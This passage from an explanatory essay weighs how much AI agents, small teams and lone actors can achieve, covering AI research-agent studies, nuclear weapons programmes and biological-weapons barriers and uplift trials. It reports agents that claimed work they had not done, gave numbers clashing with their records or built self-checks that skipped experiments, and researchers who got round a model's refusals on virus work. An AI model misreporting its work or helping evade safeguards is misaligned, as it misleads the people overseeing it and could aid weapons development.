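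If Sumner's estimate is right, each day of his supervision produced about 100 days of engineering. But he works for Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025. The translation itself is easier to verify. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the translation is in everyday use. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, which a well-off private team could afford. But Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that outsiders couldn't yet buy, and few people know any program of that size as well as he knew Bun.

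The port also had unusually favourable conditions. The old program defined what the new one should do, the work could be divided by file, the compiler located errors, and the tests showed how much remained. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* mentions another case, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler for the C language that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This compiler was a new program, but there was again an outside standard for whether it worked.

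### Open-ended research

Much research has no such standard. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiment could provide it and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. They gave agents the central question of each paper and asked its authors to grade the result like a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and internet access.

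The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the team, because nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers who wrote the original papers nevertheless rejected both manuscripts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

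The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned the good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours and, after failing to build a detector, argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers, available to the agents during the work, pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model usage unspent, so they were not held back by a shortage of labour.

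A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software, failed in much the same way, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew a machine had written the manuscripts, and they had their own views on how to approach the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They expect more time would have produced a longer paper with the same weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

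In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent test, with newer models. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to United States national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 of the resulting problems. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, mostly because they claimed work the agent had not done, reported numbers that conflicted with its records, or misdescribed what its code did.

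A score of zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because one missing record was enough to fail, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed the honesty check on 11 problems and met about 84 per cent of the scientists' individual requirements. It also did the grading, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs in detail and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted its own checks too easily. In one run, an agent wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments were complete. The program reported 41 out of 41, but the agent had built it from a list that omitted four experiments in the original plan.

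Using more agents hasn't removed the weakness. Between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server, criticised one another and wrote 936 studies. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89 per cent of recent papers by people.

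Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers and rated the agents higher for experimental rigour, at 9.02 out of 10 against 7.00 for people, according to a Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). For novelty the agents scored 7.05 and people 7.45. That gap is far smaller than the one between 20 and 89 per cent, which suggests that AI judges are not very good at recognising new ideas. They may also be too generous about rigour, since reviewers in the study who ran the code caught flaws that reviewers who read only the text had missed.

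Agents also need little equipment to produce a paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a 2026 experiment, agents received a topic of one or two sentences, chose their own questions and completed five papers, doing the computations on a laptop. AI models from two other families evaluated the papers, but their evaluations are weak evidence of the papers' quality.

Agents can do more than repeat what people have already done. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, they produced a few minor findings that interested the original researchers. But they have done far better at tasks such as the Bun port, where a compiler and a set of tests exposed their mistakes. Their success seems to depend on whether something other than their own judgement can show when they are wrong. A compiler or a proof checker does this within minutes and at almost no cost. An experiment with physical materials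 is slower and more expensive, and an agent needs somebody to carry it out. For questions such as which problem is worth a year's work, there may be no check until the year is over.

### How far a small team can stretch

Agents may therefore be most useful to someone who already has good judgement. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which agents explore many directions using few resources, and a person guides the promising ones towards results that hold up when checked. A conference accepted one paper that people and agents had produced together. The system's developers made this assessment themselves, but it fits the other tests, in which agents began with sensible ideas and then chose badly among them.

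The formula for splitting work can be used to estimate how much such a person could gain. Let *h* be the fraction of a project that still needs human time, and assume that agents do the rest instantly. One person can then do the work of at most 1/*h* people. By Sumner's estimate, *h* was about 1 per cent for the Bun port. If *h* is 20 per cent for a research project, a lone researcher can do the work of at most five people, and faster agents would not raise that limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the same limit inside a large company, where hard-to-automate tasks take up a growing share of researchers' work and could slow progress.

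In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. Agents can spend days on something that turns out to be useless. OpenAI's figures for completed work are more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They failed on 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. OpenAI chose the tasks and measured the results itself.

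OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. A small team with private money could afford the median level of use, but ten people using as much as the top tenth would need at least $17.5 million a year.

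Such a team would also depend on what the companies selling AI models allow. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids that restriction. But in tests by Lee and colleagues, the three open-weight agents met only 44 to 53 per cent of the scientists' requirements, and none of their 45 submissions passed the honesty check.

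## Nuclear weapons: a known design and a scarce material

A nuclear weapon requires a design and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. In the 1940s, governments had trouble with both. By the mid-1960s, a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates could work out a design from published sources, but making the material still took industrial plants and hundreds of people.

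### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about what they called the Nth country problem. Four states had tested nuclear weapons, and nobody knew how many others would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Analysts also didn't know how hard it would be to design a bomb without access to secret information.

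The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out what a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could do with only unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that collects declassified documents, has published the laboratory's 1967 summary report, but censors removed nearly all the technical content.

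Work began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular post at the laboratory. The team's task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small country more influence in its foreign relations. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track.

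The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took almost three and used about three person-years of labour. After a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967, Dobson and Selden spent months briefing government agencies without knowing whether the bomb would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

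They could probably have finished sooner, but they chose the harder of the two approaches that had worked in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, commented that a real government might care more about quick results.

But the three were not average physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the designers of the first bomb, they also knew that a bomb could be built and had 20 years of later publications to draw on. Outsiders can't check the verdict on their design, because the Department of Energy still withholds the report's conclusions about whether it was practicable.

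The experiment tested only the design. Nobody built the device, and the designers assumed that their imaginary country had the factories, workshops and test facilities it would need. In an appendix to the report, C. R. Henry called the fissile material "the major expense". He estimated that the plants to make it would cost about $60 million, more than half a billion dollars at today's prices. Running them would cost another $10 million a year, including wages for several hundred people.

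Frank also doubted that documents alone could turn a country into a nuclear power. He thought stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. The three physicists had shown that they understood the subject well enough to design a weapon on paper, but not that they, or anyone working from their drawings, had the tacit knowledge to make one. The physicists considered their own design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful type, without test explosions.

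### Where the Manhattan Project's money and people went

The Manhattan Project's accounts show that design was a small part of the work even for the first bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending to the end of 1945. The percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Item | Cost in millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
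| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (design and assembly of the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced the fissile material, account for 84 per cent of the total. Adding the special operating materials and the heavy water plants brings the share to just over 90 per cent. This is consistent with testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced by openparliament.ca, in which Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, said that more than 90 per cent of the project's work and money went into making nuclear material.

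The workforce was just as lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to trace employment month by month. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, a little below the usually quoted figure of 130,000. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2 per cent of the peak. The entire Nth Country Experiment took three person-years of labour, which the Manhattan Project at its peak used about every three minutes of the working day.

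Even the peak workforce understates how many people took part, because so many workers left and were replaced. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workforce turned over in an average month. Assuming an average monthly turnover of 17 per cent, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project at some point before the war ended, or roughly one American in 250.

The American project was this large partly because it came first. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different process, because nobody could be sure which would work well enough. A later project can pick one process. But the Soviet project still employed about 600,000 people, by estimates that Wellerstein mentions, even though Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American bomb. If the design had been the scarce input, stealing it should have made the Soviet project far smaller than the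 American one.

### South Africa's programme

South Africa is a better guide to how small a nuclear programme can be than either superpower, since both superpowers were in a hurry and wanted large arsenals. It pursued nuclear weapons from 1974 to 1990, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, and built six before dismantling them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993.

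South Africa gave more details at a workshop in Zimbabwe the following month. The Wilson Center's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993) puts the total cost at 700 to 800 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. About 400 people worked on the programme at any one time, and about 1,000 over its whole life. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state Atomic Energy Corporation, put the cost at under 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported $250 million. Stumpf's dollar figure understates the cost because he used the 1995 exchange rate, and in 1980 a rand was worth more than a dollar.

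Four hundred people working for ten years amount to 4,000 person-years. Ten people who spent their entire careers on the same project could supply a tenth of that.

The order of events also shows that fissile material was scarce. By Stumpf's account, the Atomic Energy Corporation completed its first full-scale device in 1977 but had no fissile material to put in it. The enrichment plant had been under construction since 1971 and yielded its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978. A second device, built that year, did not receive its material until November 1979. By then an accident had shut the plant down, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. From late 1982 the state arms company Armscor completed further devices at a rate of less than one a year, in step with the plant's output. More designers would not have speeded up the programme, because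 the uranium supply limited its pace.

South Africa also started with assets that would be hard for any private group to assemble. It mined uranium, its national atomic energy board dated from 1948, and its government could classify the whole project as top secret. The head of Armscor, Tielman de Waal, told reporters that none of the more than 1,000 participants had talked, although the superpowers had noticed preparations at a test site in 1977. Stumpf concluded that enrichment and simple weapons are within the means of "a reasonably advanced industrialised country", which is far less than the Manhattan Project suggests is needed. But even this modest programme employed 40 times as many people at once as the largest team that counts as small.

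### If a group obtained the material

A group that can't make fissile material might try to steal or buy it. Both sides in the long dispute about nuclear terrorism agree that making the material would be very difficult for terrorists. CSBA, an American defence research institute, describes four ways terrorists might acquire a nuclear weapon and calls making their own material the most difficult and least likely. Bunn, who takes the danger of nuclear terrorism very seriously, told the Canadian committee that making the material is beyond any plausible terrorist group. The two sides disagree about what happens if a group gets the material some other way.

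Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, approached the question through the physics of fission and the properties of the materials. They thought a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but potentially within the reach of a well-organised and sophisticated one. If such a group had enough material, they saw little reason to be confident that it would fail. Selden, of the Nth Country Experiment, similarly thought decades after the experiment that a terrorist group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

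Other writers thought the evidence didn't justify so much fear. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay on two books about the threat, argues that the books greatly exaggerate the danger of terrorists building a crude weapon from scratch, but also warns against complacency. Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), objected to judging each obstacle separately. A plot has to get past all of them, so imperfect defences can work well together. He also thought analysts tended to imagine an opponent who makes no mistakes, when real groups have bad luck, quarrel and misjudge things.

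The political scientist John Mueller put numbers on this idea in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed 20 things that would have to go right, from obtaining the material to setting off the finished weapon. If the chance of success at step *i* is *p*ᵢ, the chance of completing them all is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₂₀

Mueller first assumed a 50 per cent chance of success at every step, which he considered generous to the terrorists. This makes *P* 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With a one in three chance at every step, which he thought more realistic, *P* falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

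The multiplication is correct only if each *p*ᵢ is the chance that a group passes that step after passing all the earlier ones. The steps are probably not independent, because a group that has found competent people, kept its secret and obtained the material is likely to be better than average at whatever comes next.

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that 99 of every 100 groups have a 50 per cent chance of success at each step, and that the remaining group is very capable and has a 90 per cent chance. The average chance at the first step is then 50.4 per cent, close to Mueller's figure. If every group had that average chance at all 20 steps, about one in 900,000 would succeed. But the capable group has a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20 steps (0.9²⁰), so a group picked at random from the hundred has about a one in 820 chance, roughly a thousand times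 higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the capable group.

A group that fails at one step may be able to try again or find a way round it. The number of steps also depends partly on how finely an author divides the task. Splitting a step with a 50 per cent chance of success into two steps, and giving each a 50 per cent chance, halves the final estimate even though the task is the same. *P* is also the chance of success for a single attempt. With *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ, which is close to *kP* when *kP* is small.

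These objections undermine Mueller's figures more than his argument. Some connections between steps make a plot harder. Recruiting another specialist improves the chance that the device works but adds someone who might talk. Trying again after a failure takes time and may attract the police. So a group can't simply raise all its chances together, as the capable group in the example does.

In 2006 Bunn built a model with illustrative inputs and got a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Mueller's figure is for a single attempt, so the two aren't directly comparable, but no plausible number of attempts would make them agree. Most of the difference comes from judgements about how capable the groups are and how easily they could get the material, and there is very little data on either. As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government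 has ever built a nuclear weapon. That is evidence against the higher estimates, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### The position of a lone actor

Neither side of this dispute thinks a lone actor would have much chance of success. Wier and Bunn were writing about an organised group with a range of skills. One person would have to complete the same steps with nobody to share the work or catch mistakes, and only keeping the secret would be easier.

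A billionaire could have paid the full cost of South Africa's nuclear weapons program, but would have had to spend the money on a plant and several hundred employees. The billionaire could not simply buy the material either, because governments guard it and account for it. An AI model that was excellent at physics would mostly supply a weapon design, which three recent graduates already had in 1967.

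Secrecy about design still has some value. The National Security Archive, which has appealed against some of the redactions in the Livermore papers, calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, but agrees that design information deserves special protection. A leaked design changes little while the material is secure, but if material were stolen, the thieves' lack of knowledge and practical skill would be the main remaining obstacle.

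All this depends on the fact that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are not readily found in nature and are difficult to make. Bunn told the Canadian committee that nature had been kind in this respect. Bostrom has imagined a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from common materials. In that world, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden would have done most of the work needed to build a bomb.

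## Biological and chemical weapons: cheap materials and scarce skill

Biological and chemical weapons are closer than nuclear weapons to Bostrom's "easy nukes" in the materials they require. Many of the inputs have ordinary uses in medicine, farming and industry, and governments guard few of them as closely as enriched uranium. Several states built such weapons in the twentieth century, so anyone who tries today would be repeating earlier work. If money and materials were the main obstacles, we would expect small groups to have used these weapons often and killed very large numbers of people.

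In 2008 a United States commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No group had carried out a mass-casualty biological attack by then. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), the physician Amesh Adalja attributes the prediction to the standard view that simpler laboratory methods and widespread natural sources make such weapons easy to obtain. He credits Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons programmes, with identifying another requirement, tacit knowledge.

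### Why written instructions are not enough

A biologist who has grown cells for years may quickly see that something is wrong with a culture but be unable to list the signs. A beginner with the same equipment and instructions may miss the problem and continue work that has already failed. Living material also varies from day to day, and experienced workers make small corrections that nobody writes down. A beginner has to find these by trial and error or learn them from someone who knows, and money helps mainly because it can pay for such a teacher.

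The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes rarely get the results they expect, however much they spend. In an earlier article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference between programmes to their organisation, management and social environment. If practical skill passes between people who work together, a programme will lose some of it by separating its specialists or replacing them often.

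She also finds that secrecy makes these problems worse, because a covert programme has to restrict who can learn from whom. Ten people in one building can talk freely, but they can't ask a stranger why an experiment keeps failing or visit a laboratory that has solved the problem. Someone working alone doesn't even have teammates to ask. Wiles worked for seven years without asking colleagues for help, but he already had the skills he needed.

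Three biologists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and their co-authors think people rely too much on this barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes between knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge that a group holds collectively. It also ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. In their view, much of the literature on tacit knowledge concerns this last skill, which someone repeating known work may not need.

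American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an annual genetic engineering competition. These figures have been cited as evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics. Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence about a beginner working alone, but they do show that many people already have basic skills. A lone actor need not be a beginner, and someone with years of laboratory experience has already overcome much of the barrier.

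### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and income from its businesses. The most detailed account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. According to NTI, the research drew on long interviews with leading members, some of them on death row.

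On 20 March 1995 the sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack injured more than 5,500 people and eventually killed thirteen, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. An earlier attack in Matsumoto had killed eight. These were among the worst chemical attacks by any non-government group, but they fell far short of the sect's aim of killing enough people to bring down the Japanese state. The sect rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid, so the death toll is an imperfect measure of what it could have done with more time.

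The biological programme did much worse, causing no known deaths despite repeated attempts over several years. Danzig, a former United States Navy secretary, explained the difference at the report's launch by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can rely more on written procedures (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The sect's leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had been a graduate student in virology. He had far more training than most people, but it didn't give him the practical experience the work required.

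Danzig and colleagues also blame the sect's strict hierarchy, which made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. Ouagrham-Gormley likewise counts Aum among the programmes that organisational problems held back. A small team of equals might avoid this weakness, since anyone could say that an experiment had failed, but it would have far less money and fewer people to replace those who made mistakes.

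Aum is only one case, and an odd one, because its leader's religious beliefs influenced its choices. A more level-headed group might have given up sooner or done better. Still, Aum's failure is evidence against the claim that money and a few science graduates are enough.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In autumn 2001, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to addresses in the United States. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had made and sent the spores alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

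The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review its scientific methods. The council's committee agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the strain of anthrax. But the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, called the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The committee did not contradict the FBI's naming of Ivins, and the FBI replied that its case also rested on conventional detective work.

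If the FBI was right, Ivins did alone what Aum's well-funded biologists could not. He had worked with anthrax for many years in vaccine research. His employer provided the laboratory and safety equipment, and had spent decades building up the expertise around him. Like Wiles at Princeton, he could have fitted a private project into his ordinary job. He would have been acting alone only in the sense that nobody else knew what he was doing. Someone who had to acquire the same skill and equipment from scratch would have faced problems much more like Aum's.

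The comparison depends on the FBI's conclusion, which is probably correct but unproven. The two death tolls are also a poor guide to ability, because nobody knows how many people the sender of the letters meant to kill.

### The record of lone actors

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) compared lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lone actors mostly adjusted their plans to what they could manage, and their plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent. Ackerman and Pinson still considered them a real threat, especially for the disruption they could cause. Pinson said at an event that such people "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares" (reported in *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, from START, a terrorism research centre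 at the University of Maryland).

START has since updated and extended its data. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes three collections, which partly overlap.

| Collection | Period | Size | Acting alone | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a known or possible ideological motive | 1990–2024 | 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempts | 14% of events | 546 |
| Criminal events | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 events, including 48 attacks or attempts | 87% of events | At least 64 |
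| Individual people, with either kind of motive | 1932–2024 | 541 people | 34% of people | No overall total given |

Slightly under half of the 593 events reached an attack or an attempt. The others ended earlier because the plotters gave up or the police stopped them. The 284 attacks killed 546 people, an average of about two each, and only 65 of the attacks are known to have killed anyone. More than four-fifths of the attacks used a chemical agent. Only 28 used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have involved toxins, poisons that are produced by living things and do not spread from person to person. Of the 184 people who acted alone, 136 had criminal rather than ideological motives.

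Binder finds that most of the people in the data had little skill or experience in chemistry or biology. The few cases of sophisticated biological work were crimes involving insiders, which supports the contrast between Aum and Ivins. But low skill didn't always mean low casualties. Twelve people in the data carried out plots that each killed at least five others, for a total of 203 deaths and an average of about 17 each. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Their death tolls were comparable to those of other kinds of mass murder, and far too low to make a weapon transformative.

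The data come entirely from public sources, which biases them. More than a third of the people worked in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than most others. Education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people, so the finding about low skill rests partly on judgement. The data also omit undiscovered plots, and careful, capable people are more likely to escape discovery. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss, though investigators might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. The record is therefore better evidence that no lone actor has carried out an attack on that scale than that none has come close.

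Nearly all of these events also took place before AI models could give detailed help with laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written questions about biology. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a high score on these questions doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

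Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

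The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so AI made no measurable difference. Both groups did much worse than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40 per cent for the AI group and 19 per cent for the internet group, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

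With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. To get more from the data, they pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model compares the two groups by the ratio

*R* = *p*ₐ/*p*ᵢ

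where *p*ₐ is the chance that a participant with AI completes a task and *p*ᵢ is the chance for a participant with only the internet. When *R* is 1, AI makes no difference. For a typical task of this kind they estimated an *R* of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. The model put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85 per cent.

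The estimated *R* from the model for completing all three tasks in the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the *R* of 1.42 across the three tasks would wrongly give a combined *R* of about 2.9 (1.42³).

AI helped more visibly with partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of them. 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and those in the AI group finished about six days sooner. The high success rate without AI also supports Jia and colleagues, since specialists had expected beginners to struggle with a skill normally learned from a mentor. But few participants in either group could do everything the core sequence required.

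The trial was in some ways easier than working alone, because it provided a stocked laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had about 156 hours each and could not study between sessions, whereas someone with a private laboratory could keep trying for years. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done as well as read about it.

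### Bad advice or unskilled hands

At first, the trial seemed to show that a lack of practical skill held people back. In one core task, participants had to choose suitable materials before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked, so the 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of those who had a chance, compared with 21 per cent of all participants. The models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several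 of the same mistakes.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The gain would probably be smaller, because people who chose well the first time may also have been better at the laboratory work. Even so, a current model would probably help more with such choices than the trial results indicate. The trial provides less evidence about whether better models can replace hands-on practice.

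AI helped beginners much more in a study whose problems could be solved entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave laboratory tasks to employees with no experience of such work. It defined real uplift as AI raising beginners' practical skills until they can do the work competently. AI agents that can do the work of a software team don't remove the need for those skills, because somebody still has to do the physical work.

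### Judgements about newer models

AI companies also assess their own models before release. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with existing chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached a higher threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors if its safeguards were removed.

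MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, explains that the lower threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds. They may know more than the trial's beginners did, and the models have improved since mid-2025. These differences could explain why the threshold seems at odds with the trial, where AI barely changed how many people finished. A company may also treat a model as dangerous before it has proof, since waiting could lead to harm. Anthropic expected a weaker model, Sonnet 5, to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and was unsure how much it might speed up those with expertise.

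Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, makes a similar distinction in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. She says that AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. The same report describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways round the restrictions after the model refused. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't establish that anyone intended harm.

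Newer trials have not yet settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a test in which beginners used either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped beginners, but the sample was small and included one extreme result, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

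None of these trials covers trained biologists who have access to a laboratory but a gap in one speciality, the people who may have the most to gain. Such biologists already have what Aum's lacked, and a model might give them advice they would otherwise need from a colleague. METR says studies of experts will be much harder to run than the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

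## Advanced AI: the cost of computing power and how fast it falls

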